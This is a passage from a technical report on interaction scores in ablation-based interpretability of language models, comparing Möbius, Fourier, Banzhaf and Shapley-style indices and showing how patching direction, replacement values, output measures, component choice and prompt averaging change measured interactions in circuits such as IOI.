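Suppose two heads each output +1 or −1 equally often, always agree, and have their outputs multiplied by a later layer. When both output +1, the ANOVA interaction with independent draws is 1, because randomly replacing either head's output would reduce the average product to 0. The Wick interaction is 0, because the product is 1 on every natural input, so its value here is not unusual. MacLeod and colleagues suggest looking for new interactions of this kind to detect anomalous behaviour in a deployed model.

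### Three-way XOR

The exclusive or (XOR) of three binary inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose all three inputs are 1 and treat each as a component. With zero ablation, removing one input changes the output from 1 to 0, removing two gives 1, and removing all three gives 0. The damage, or drop in output, is 1, 0 and 1 respectively. This gives main effects of 1, pair interactions of 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and a third-order interaction of 1 − 3(1) − 3(−2) = 4. Starting with all inputs absent and measuring the gain in output from restoring them gives the same coefficients.

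We now replace each absent input with a fair coin flip and average the output over the flips. Unless all three inputs are present, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average is ½. If we start with every input absent, restoring one or two changes nothing and restoring the third adds ½. The only nonzero Möbius coefficient is therefore the third-order one. The table shows the other scores, measured from the state with every input absent, so positive values correspond to increases in the output.

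| Score | Zeros: single | Zeros: pair | Zeros: triple | Coins: single | Coins: pair | Coins: triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fourier | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/16 | 1/16 | −1/16 |
| Banzhaf | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 0 | 4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, ℓ = 2 | 1 | −2/3 | none | 0 | 1/6 | none |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | 1/3 | 0 | none | −1/12 | 1/4 | none |

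When ablated inputs are replaced with zeros, the Möbius pair coefficient is nonzero and the Banzhaf pair score is zero. When they are replaced with coin flips, the Möbius coefficient is zero and the Banzhaf score is nonzero. With zero ablation, the Banzhaf score averages over the third input being 0 or 1, and the pair's interaction has opposite signs in those two cases, so it cancels. With coin flips, ablating the third input already averages over those two values, so the pair interacts only when the third input is present.

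In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar and colleagues (June 2026) published a theorem about the coin-flip case, in which a model perfectly predicts the XOR of three independent fair coins. The theorem gives each pair of inputs a Shapley interaction of +¼ or −¼, depending on the output, but Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of zero. They conclude that pair scores either omit a third-order effect or wrongly count part of it as a pair effect.

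The pairs score zero only when the highest order, ℓ, is at least three. With ℓ = 2, the sharing rules give the nonzero values in the table. With ℓ = 3, both indices equal the Möbius coefficients, so each pair scores zero and the triple scores ½. Information is lost only if the researcher discards the triple's score. The zeros also depend on the reference state. If we measure damage from the intact model, the same coin-flip XOR looks like a chain of three components worth half a unit, so each pair has an interaction of −½.

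Aghilar and colleagues describe the result as an exact failure on the smallest example, not a universal impossibility. They extend it only to systems whose Möbius coefficients are all zero below the third order, and note that other systems need their own analysis. Their claim that signed pair scores "fundamentally conflate" different mechanisms therefore goes further than the proof.

They also trained small networks on the XOR task and compared the sizes of their own measures and the pair scores. For the Shapley interaction index, the ratio was about 411. The theorem implies a ratio of about 2, since their synergy value for a pair is ½ and the pair score has size ¼. The ratio was probably so much larger because they averaged signed scores over many inputs, so values of +¼ and −¼ cancelled. If so, averaging the sizes of the scores instead would remove much of the apparent failure.

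### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

The alternative that Aghilar and colleagues propose gives each component three numbers. Let L(K) be the loss when only the components in K are present. Adding component i reduces the loss by

G(i | K) = L(K) − L(K with i added).

Let π be this gain when K is empty. Then

- uniqueness U is the smallest gain over every K,
- redundancy R is π − U,
- synergy S is the largest gain over every K, minus π.

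U, R and S add up to the largest gain. Each XOR input with coin-flip replacement has U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½, because an input helps only when both of the others are present. Uniqueness (U) can be negative, as for Name Mover 9.6 in the IOI experiment, which means the component makes the output worse in at least one state.

For pairs, they measure the interaction in every state of the other components. In this report's notation, synergy is the size of the most negative D(T | W), and redundancy is the size of the most positive one. Either is zero if no value has the relevant sign. (Their formula has the opposite sign because it measures reductions in loss.) A pair can have both synergy and redundancy if it behaves like a chain in one state and like backups in another, which a single average would hide.

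That is an advantage, but the values also omit how many partners an input needs. An input to a two-way XOR has the same profile of 0, 0 and ½ as an input to a three-way XOR. Every pair in the three-way XOR also gets a synergy of ½, although no pair achieves anything without the third input. Under the theorem, this same leakage from triples to pairs is a flaw in the Shapley interaction index.

The split between redundancy and synergy also depends on the reference state. In the invented example, restoring A undoes 0.7 of damage when B and C are both missing, 0.9 when only B is missing and 0.2 in the other two states. By the formulas, A's uniqueness is 0.2, its redundancy 0.5 and its synergy 0.2. If π were instead the gain with everything else intact, A's redundancy would be 0 and its synergy 0.7. The same change would turn all the synergy in the coin-flip XOR into redundancy.

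So the theorem is an argument only against reading pair scores on their own. A single number can't represent three independent quantities, but a complete set of Möbius or Fourier coefficients reproduces the whole ablation table. If that table records the loss, a researcher can calculate uniqueness, redundancy and synergy from the coefficients, but generally can't calculate the coefficients from those three values.

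Jansma's decomposition also separates unique, redundant and synergistic effects, but it keeps more detail by allowing redundancy between groups of causes as well as between single causes. For a two-way XOR whose inputs are each 1 with probability q, it gives a redundancy of |1 − 2q| and a synergy of 1 − |1 − 2q|. The effect is therefore all synergy when q is 0.5 and 80% redundancy when q is 0.1. The number of terms grows from 18 for three causes to 166 for four, and Jansma considers about five causes the practical limit.

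### Choosing a score

For a small group of components with a complete table, a researcher can calculate J(T, p) at densities of 0, ½ and 1. The choice of score may matter little if the three values are close, but otherwise it should depend on which ablated models are of interest. When the components are all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a density of ½ removes about 72 of them. A Banzhaf score therefore mostly describes a badly damaged model and is a poor guide to the effect of removing two heads from the intact model.

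| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How far the damage from removing a set from the working model departs from what its subsets predict | Möbius coefficient, from intact |
| What a set contributes jointly when nothing else in the group is working | Möbius coefficient, from fully ablated |
| How much of the variation across random half-ablated models comes from a set | Squared Fourier coefficient |
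| How components interact on average when each of the others is as likely to be missing as present | Banzhaf interaction |
| How they interact on average over every level of damage to the rest | Shapley interaction |
| How to divide the total damage up to a chosen order while leaving lower-order terms as measured | Shapley-Taylor |
| Which terms up to a chosen order best predict the ablations while matching the total damage | Faith-Shap |
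| Whether a combination of outputs has an unusual effect on one input | Functional ANOVA for independent outputs, Wick for dependent ones |
| How much a component's usefulness varies with what else is present | Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy |

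## How far does an interaction depend on the way components are chosen and removed?

Researchers compute interaction scores from ablation results, which can differ even for the same model and task. The results depend on which run they patch, what they insert, how they measure the output, what they count as a component and which prompts they average over. Any of these choices can create an interaction, hide one or reverse its sign.

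### Removing a component or restoring it

Any attention head can be noised (removed from the normal, or "clean", run) or denoised (restored to the corrupted run). These two patched runs and the two unpatched runs give four outputs.

| | Head from clean prompt | Head from corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest from clean prompt | Y₁₁ (normal run) | Y₁₀ (noising) |
| Rest from corrupted prompt | Y₀₁ (denoising) | Y₀₀ (corrupted run) |

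The "rest" is everything else in the residual stream at the point where the head adds its result. It consists of the stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Later layers run as usual in all four cases.

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀, which is the head's main effect. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀. Proposition 3.1 of Vaidyanathan and colleagues states how the two are related:

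NIE = PIE + INT, where INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

INT is the pair interaction between the head and the rest, with its sign reversed. It is positive if the head has more effect when the rest is clean, as when the two form a chain, and negative if the head has less effect, as when the rest contains backups for it. The equation follows from algebra and holds for any model, so only the size of INT is an empirical question.

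For Name Mover 9.9 on the IOI task, INT (2.281) is almost as large as PIE (2.575), a difference of 0.294. The table compares this head with four others. Its values are average logit differences over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and its ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | PIE (restored) | INT | NIE (removed) | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
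| 9.6, Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6, S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5, Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7, Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Even the sign of head 9.6's effect depends on whether the head is restored in the corrupted run or removed from the normal run. Restoring it shifts the output toward the correct name more than restoring any other head except 9.9, but removing it also shifts the output toward the correct name.

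Heads 8.6 and 5.5 seem useless when restored because of the names in the corrupted prompts. Each corrupted prompt has the same template as its clean prompt but three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and neither "Mary" nor "John" appears. Restoring a head that helps the Name Movers find "Mary" doesn't help when the prompt has no "Mary" to copy.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of all heads on several tasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only changes one word between singular and plural. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In larger models the rankings were sometimes nearly unrelated, with correlations of 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2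 medium and 0.10 for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 XL. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. These figures may overstate the disagreement that matters, since they include many heads with effects close to zero, but the table shows that the top of the ranking changes too.

The correlation is higher for similar prompts because INT can be large only if changing the prompt substantially alters both the head's output and the rest of the stream. Similar prompts are not better for this reason, since a corrupted prompt with swapped names still contains a name twice, and patching therefore leaves the detection of repetition mostly intact. All four Induction heads then fall out of the top 26 by NIE, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names.

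Denoising can also hide an interaction inside a single component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" if it receives both words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the circuit. But in a run on random words, restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because that output already combines the two words. Restoring only the head has no effect. An experimenter who only restored components one at a time would see the neuron's large effect but miss the earlier steps it depends on.

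### What replaces the component's output

The replacement value matters even in the simplest interacting network. Suppose a later layer multiplies the outputs of heads A and B, which are x and y on the clean prompt, and the experimenter replaces them with x′ and y′. The interaction is then

I(A, B) = −(x − x′)(y − y′).

The size of the interaction depends on how far each replacement is from the original value, and its sign depends on whether each replacement is higher or lower than the original. If x and y are both 3, the four outputs give the following results.

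| Replacement | x′ and y′ | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(AB) | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| Mean | 2 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Another prompt | 4 and 1 | −3 | 6 | 5 | +2 |

The differences remain after averaging over many prompts. Let μ and ν be the average outputs of the two heads, and let C be their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. The average interaction is −(μν + C) with zero ablation and −C with mean ablation. With resample ablation, it is −2C if both replacements come from the same prompt and −C if they come from separate prompts. If the two outputs vary independently, C is zero, so the average interaction with mean ablation is zero even though the layer multiplies the outputs. With zero ablation it is −μν, which is nonzero unless one of the averages is zero.

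Unlike mean ablation, zero ablation removes a head's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads that emerge when language models are trained to reason, uses this difference to explain why the two methods measure different kinds of importance. Under mean ablation, performance fell from about 60 to about 50 whether the removed heads were a set of "reasoning" heads or a set from the base model, so the test barely distinguished the two sets.

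Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. "Deletion" removes information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into an incoherent state. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the model needs the component. To keep spoofing small, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least damage on average. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output.

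No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than optimal ablation. A random replacement does the average of the damage done by its possible values, which cannot be less than the damage done by the least harmful of them. On IOI, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP layer did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the excess damage from these other methods is all spoofing, so most of the damage they measure for a typical component comes from the replacement.

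These figures are for single components. Optimal ablation is harder to use for interactions because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. If the experimenter finds new constants for every set, A and B have different replacements when removed together than when removed alone, and the interaction partly measures that change. Keeping the constants from the single ablations avoids this problem, but they may not be optimal for the pair.

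The sign of an effect is often more stable than its size when the replacement method changes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared swapping, zeroing and averaging the outputs of groups of components. The first MLP layer ranked first with all three methods. In both groups examined closely, the contrast between swapping and removing had the same sign for zero and mean ablation, though its size varied. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used two methods to measure the interactions among the first four MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task.

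| MLP layers | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

All six signs agree, but the interaction between layers 2 and 3 is about a third smaller with resample ablation. Erramilli found that three IOI group interactions ranked in the same order by size with mean and zero ablation. Both comparisons are reassuring, but each covers only one small model and a few components already known to be important.

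Researchers can also ablate a model's weights instead of its activations on a particular input. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues that the two methods measure different quantities, and that redundancy routinely makes those quantities differ. Its idealized theory becomes less accurate as a particular interaction term grows. Across 39 ablation configurations in five trained networks, the size of this term strongly predicted the theory's accuracy. However, a threshold that seemed to separate success from failure in the first 14 configurations did not hold in the other 25, so there is no known cutoff below which the interaction is safe to ignore.

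### States the model never reaches

An ablated network may be in a state that no input produces. For example, replacing a head's output with its mean may insert a zero when the head only ever outputs +1 or −1. Even when each inserted value occurs naturally, the combination may not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a network whose natural states fill a disc of radius r. Taking one coordinate from a state at the right edge and the other from a state at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same problem occurs for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

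Such states matter if they activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and three hidden units. A positive total output means "class A". The third unit outputs

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄),

which is zero for every natural state of either class. They then take a class B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), and add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The network now outputs 0.5, so the patch seems to have found what makes an input class A. But all of the output comes from the third unit, which no natural class A input ever activates.

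Making any one or two of the three coordinate changes leaves the output at zero, but making all three raises it to 0.5. When the changed coordinates are treated as components, this is a pure third-order interaction of 0.5, measured as a gain in output. The measurement is correct, but the interaction comes from a route that the network does not use on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of intervening on real networks produce unnatural states, though they stress that these states are often harmless. For example, a change that later layers do not respond to cannot affect the output. A spurious interaction is a problem for someone who wants to know how the intact model works, but not for someone who wants to predict what the ablated model will do.

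The way the prompt is corrupted can have the same effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared replacing a key word with a similar one and adding random noise to the vector that represents it. With noise, Duplicate Token head 0.10 seemed to harm performance on IOI, although it normally helps. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern. On a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a replaced word. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words because the corrupted prompt is then one the model might plausibly receive.

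### The scale of the output

Components that do not interact on one measure can interact on another. Suppose the model chooses between two names, and removing either head A or head B lowers the right name's logit by 2 relative to the wrong name's, whether or not the other head is present. The table shows the damage on four measures for two prompts. The right name starts with a logit lead of 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other.

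| Measure | Lead of 3: one removed | Both removed | Interaction | Lead of 1: one removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.22 | 0.68 | +0.24 | 0.46 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Loss | 0.26 | 1.26 | +0.74 | 1.00 | 2.74 | +0.74 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When measured by accuracy, the heads look like perfect backups on one prompt and a perfect chain on the other, even though nothing about the heads differs between the prompts. The results differ because removing either head alone leaves the correct name ahead on the first prompt but not on the second. Measuring probability gives a milder version of the same reversal, because a change in logits affects probability most when the two names are nearly level. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point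 or by 40, depending on the starting point.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each component's addition to the residual stream changes it by an amount that depends little on the logit difference's starting value. Measuring probability can also hide harmful components, since a probability already close to zero can't fall much further. When they corrupted IOI prompts by replacing a name, they detected both Negative Name Movers using the logit difference but only one using probability.

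An interaction that appears only in accuracy is weak evidence that the components affect each other, though accuracy may be the right measure for someone who only cares whether the model answers correctly. Some interactions remain under any change of scale. If removing B harms the output when A is present and improves it when A is missing, both effects keep their signs on every measure that rises with the logit difference. On average, the heads outside the IOI circuit show this pattern.

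Even the logit difference is not perfectly additive, because of layer normalization. Before turning the residual stream into logits, GPT-2 divides it by the standard deviation of its entries to keep its scale constant. Suppose head A adds 6 units in favour of the right name, and head B adds only irrelevant material that raises the standard deviation from 1 to 2.

| Heads removed | Support for the right name | Divisor | Logit difference | Damage |
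|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | any | 0 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 | −3 |
| A and B | 0 | any | 0 | 3 |

The interaction is 3 − 3 + 3 = 3. It has the sign of redundancy, although B is not a backup for A and neither head uses the other's output. A researcher can test whether rescaling causes the interaction by holding the divisor at its value from the intact run. Removing B then does no damage, the damage from removing A is still 3, and the interaction disappears. In a real model, layer normalization also precedes every attention and MLP layer, so the same rescaling can change what later components compute. Holding only the last divisor constant will not remove all of these effects.

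### What counts as one component

Merging two components turns the interaction between them into part of a main effect. In the invented example with three components, A and B have main effects of 0.2 and 0.1 and an interaction of 0.7. Merged into one component, they have a main effect of 1.0 and an interaction with C of 1.1 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.4. A and C do not interact, so the −0.4 is the sum of the interaction between B and C (−0.2) and the third-order interaction (−0.2). A study of whole layers can therefore find few interactions in a network whose heads interact strongly. Zhang and Nanda found a related effect in factual recall. Restoring several adjacent MLP layers together localized the effect to particular layers more sharply than summing the effects of restoring each layer separately.

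A different choice of coordinates can also remove an interaction entirely. Erramilli showed this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers and labels which directions in the residual stream hold each variable. Two of the programs detect an A followed by a B, one storing the answer as a number and the other as true or false. A third, used as a control, only reports a property of the current letter.

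Erramilli ran the programs on all 243 possible sequences of the letters A, B and C, which gave 1,215 positions with a preceding letter, and tried to predict the detector from each of two sets of coordinates. The full set includes the finished detector, so an additive model predicts it perfectly. The restricted set contains only the current and previous letters, and an additive model explains about half of the variance. Adding products of pairs makes the prediction perfect again, and the method correctly selects the product of "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B". The control program needs no pair term with either set.

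The figure of one half depends on the inputs. If the three letters are equally common, the pattern occurs at one position in nine and the detector's variance is 8/81. Additive terms account for half of it, 4/81. If A and B each made up a tenth of the letters, the additive share would fall to 18%. The size of the interaction therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as the coordinates, even when the program stays the same.

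These predictions show how the detector depends on the letters, but not whether the program's output depends on the detector. To test that, Erramilli set the detector's coordinates to zero just before the output and then replaced them with each reconstruction in turn. The table gives R², the share of the output's variance that the result predicts on new inputs.

| Detector coordinates | Number program | True/false program |
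|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Set to zero | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| Rebuilt from additive terms | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |
| Rebuilt with pair terms | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The value here is as low as −0.51 because zero ablation again creates an unnatural state. It switches off both the "true" and "false" coordinates, whereas the true/false program normally sets exactly one of them. A researcher who didn't account for this might conclude that the detector does more than carry the answer.

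A trained language model, unlike a compiled one, has no labeled variables, and its natural units may not be heads or neurons. Parameter decomposition aims to learn better units from the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple parts that add up to the original weights. A second network estimates which parts the model needs for each token. Training penalizes changes in the model's output when the unneeded parts are ablated, fully or partly, in any combination.

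This is stricter than requiring only that all the unneeded parts can be removed together. Suppose two parts cancel each other out, so that removing either one does one unit of damage but removing both does none. Their interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Braun and colleagues count both parts as needed, although a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would count both as unneeded.

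If the training succeeded perfectly, removing any set of parts that a token doesn't need would do no damage, so every main effect and interaction among those parts would be zero for that token. In practice the method can only sample combinations, some at random and some chosen by an optimizer to do as much damage as possible. The parts that a token does need can still interact in any way, so the method confines interactions to fewer parts but doesn't eliminate them. Some of the parts it finds in the attention layers span several heads, which suggests that some interactions between heads come from dividing a single operation among several components.

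### Averaging over prompts

Most studies report the average effect over many prompts. Since an interaction is a sum of effects, the interaction computed from these averages equals the average of the interactions on individual prompts, so positive and negative values can cancel. For example, the average can be zero when two heads are perfect backups on half the prompts and form a perfect chain on the other half.

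| | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(AB) | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup prompts | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Chain prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The heads interact as strongly as possible on every prompt, but these interactions cancel in the average, so the heads look independent and an additive model predicts all three average effects exactly. Averaging cannot make heads appear to interact if they don't interact on any prompt, because the average of zeros is zero.

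In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report an average interaction of −0.015 between backup head 10.10 and the three Name Movers, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.016. The interval is narrow because there are 1,000 pairs of prompts. It implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 across pairs, as large as the average interaction for backup head 10.2. The near-zero average is therefore compatible with sizeable interactions in both directions. Some of the spread could come from the replacement names, since each clean prompt has only one corrupted partner. Averaging over several partners for each clean prompt would separate this variation from differences between the clean prompts.

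Reversals are more likely if the model solves different versions of a task in different ways. IOI prompts come in two orders, called ABBA ("Mary and John ... John ... Mary") and BABA ("John and Mary ... John ... Mary"). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2 uses different algorithms for the two orders. The circuits for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by template and then by language. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found groups of templates for the same task whose circuits shared almost no connections.

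Low overlap could partly reflect unstable methods for finding circuits, so a stronger test is whether a circuit from one version explains the model's behaviour on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tried this with variants that changed features such as the number of people or the syntax, using 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 new ones to test it. Circuits carried over in fewer than half of the pairs of variants. However, Erramilli's three IOI group interactions kept the same order of size in all eight combinations of four sentence frames and two name orders. Results for large groups may therefore be more stable than those for individual connections.

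None of these three circuit studies measured whether interactions change sign between templates. A researcher who has kept the result for each prompt can check this without extra ablations, because the same four outputs give an interaction for every prompt and an average for every template. Averaging the absolute values of the interactions would also prevent cancellation, but random variation would then look like an interaction, so the average needs to be compared with the variation expected from the choice of replacement alone.

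## When can higher-order interactions be left out?

There are usually too many interactions to measure them all. Twenty components have 1,048,575 main effects and interactions, of which only 210 are main effects or pairwise interactions. Leaving out the higher-order interactions makes the experiment feasible, but the predictions are only as reliable as the reason for expecting the omitted terms not to matter.

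### Deleting terms and refitting them

There are two ways to truncate a decomposition at order k. Deletion keeps the Möbius terms up to order k unchanged and drops the rest. Refitting keeps the same terms but chooses new values for them to predict the measured damage as closely as possible. The table applies both to the invented three-component example. The refitted models include a constant and minimize the squared error over all eight masks, weighted equally. The last column gives the root-mean-square error over those masks.

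| Model | Constant | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Predicted Δ(ABC), actually 1.1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, deletion | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | – | – | 0.8 | 0.278 |
| Order 1, refitted | −0.075 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 | – | – | – | 1.075 | 0.171 |
| Order 2, deletion | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.071 |
| Order 2, refitted | −0.025 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 1.125 | 0.025 |

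At order two, deleting the third-order term leaves the predictions for seven masks exact and the eighth off by 0.2. Refitting spreads the missing term evenly, so every prediction is off by 0.025, including the one for the intact model. At order one, the two methods disagree about which component matters most. Deletion ranks C first because it uses effects in the intact model, while refitting ranks A first because A matters much more once B is ablated.

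With equal weights, refitting keeps the Fourier terms up to order k, and its mean squared error is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients above that order. Marichal and Mathonet note in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) that the highest-order coefficients of such a fit are Banzhaf interaction indices, like the 0.6 for A and B. Other weights give other coefficients, and *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) defines a family of them. As the mask density falls towards zero, the refitted coefficients approach the Möbius coefficients.

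An estimate that leaves out higher-order interactions can get worse as it keeps more terms. Teo (2026), in *Pairwise Approximation Can Select the Wrong Multi-Robot Plan*, measured how much of a map four exploring robots deliver to their base, for all 16 subsets of the team. Effects are gains relative to an empty team. For the best plan on one map, the single-robot terms sum to 2.50, the pair terms to −3.09, and the triple terms to 1.77, and the fourth-order term is −0.39. The total is 0.79, so the team delivers 79% of the map, but keeping only the single-robot and pair terms gives −0.59, which is impossible for a share.

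Teo then used each model to choose among eight plans on each of seven maps. Deletion at order two led to a worse plan than the exact score did on six maps, the refitted pair model on three, and deletion at order one on one. With a second set of plans, the counts were six, three and three. The refitted model had an advantage because the data used to fit it included the full team's score, which it was then used to predict.

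The sums swing like this when team members duplicate each other's work. An area that all four robots see counts once in the total, but it contributes 4 to the single-robot terms, −6 to the pairs, 4 to the triples and −1 to the last term. The same happens with a chain of ten components, measured from the intact model, because removing any one of them does as much damage as removing all ten. That damage is one unit, but the predicted damage is 10 units if we keep only the first-order terms, −35 if we keep terms up to order two and 85 if we keep terms up to order three.

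### How small terms add up

Deletion's error for a set is the sum of the dropped interactions inside it. If no interaction of order j is larger than ε_j in size, then for a set of m components

|error| ≤ Σ (m choose j) ε_j, summed over j from k + 1 to m.

This bound holds for any network, but it can be large when there are many terms. Suppose each of 20 components has a main effect of 0.1 and each pair has an interaction of 0.01. When any two components are ablated, the main effects account for 0.2 of the 0.21 units of damage, so an additive model seems accurate. When all 20 are ablated, the main effects sum to 2.0 and the 190 pair interactions sum to 1.9, so the additive model misses almost half of the damage from these two orders. If each higher-order interaction is a tenth the size of an interaction one order below, the interactions of all orders sum to 3.7, nearly twice the sum of the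 main effects.

This is the worst case, since all the terms have the same sign. If the signs were random, the 190 pair interactions would typically have a sum of magnitude about 0.14. But the signs may not be random in practice. In the IOI circuit, all 36 interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured between S-Inhibition heads and the heads upstream of them were negative.

A single large high-order term is just as dangerous to leave out. With k components that are perfect backups for one another, the only nonzero interaction term has order k. Without that term, the model predicts no damage from any ablation, which is correct except when all k components are removed. Refitting at a low order hardly helps. With ten backups, removing all ten causes damage of 1, but an additive model fitted with equal weight on every mask predicts 0.011, and a model that also includes pairwise terms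 predicts 0.055. The additive model's root-mean-square error is still only 0.03, because just one of the 1,024 masks removes all ten components.

### Separate routes to the output

Components cannot interact if their effects reach the output separately and add up there. Suppose the damage is the sum of two functions, each depending only on its own separate group of components. Then every interaction that includes components from both groups is zero, whatever its order. Since neither function depends on the other group's components, each function's values in the alternating sum appear in pairs with opposite signs and cancel.

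Tracr, the compiler from Erramilli's experiment, mostly builds networks of this kind. It stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT, the interaction between a component and the rest of the stream, in 129 Tracr programs. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output. An interaction can arise only where an operation combines the patched component with something else that the corrupted input changes, for example when the program compares two counts. Methods that pass tests on compiled programs may therefore never have been tested on a serious interaction.

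The components of a trained transformer share one residual stream, and each layer normalizes the whole stream before reading from it, so the components are not separated in this way. They could interact even if all processing were linear, because one component can feed another. If an MLP layer responds to an attention head's output, removing either the head or the layer removes that response.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* analyzes the interaction between a head and the MLP in the same layer. To a first approximation, removing the head changes the MLP's output in proportion to what the head wrote to the residual stream, with an error that grows with the square of that amount. If the output measure is linear in the residual stream after that layer, the pair interaction under zero ablation is the negative of the MLP response lost by removing the head.

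Two components have separable effects only if neither feeds into the other and no later nonlinear operation takes input from both. Attention heads in the same layer always meet the first condition because they run in parallel, but in a trained model they generally fail the second.

### Smooth responses

A gentler condition allows interactions but limits their size. Give each component a gate that runs from 0, where its output is intact, to 1, where the replacement has fully taken over, with mixtures of the two in between. Let D be the damage as a function of the gates. The main effect of A is the integral of D's slope as A's gate moves from 0 to 1. The interaction of A and B is the change in that main effect when B's gate also moves from 0 to 1, which gives

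I(A, B) = ∫∫ ∂²D / ∂g_A ∂g_B, integrated over both gates from 0 to 1.

An interaction of order k is the k-th mixed derivative integrated over its k gates, with all other gates at 0. (Using the output instead of the damage reverses the sign.) *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (2024) proves the general formula for decompositions that measure from a fixed reference point. An interaction therefore can't exceed the largest value of its mixed derivative over those gates. Partial ablations shrink higher-order interactions faster than lower-order ones. If the derivatives are roughly constant, moving every gate a tenth of the way makes main effects 10 times smaller, pair interactions 100 times smaller and third-order interactions 1,000 times smaller.

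Proposition 3.2 of Vaidyanathan and colleagues applies the same calculus to INT. Let δ_M be the difference in a component's output between the clean and corrupted prompts, and δ_B the difference in everything else that enters the stream at the same point. Then

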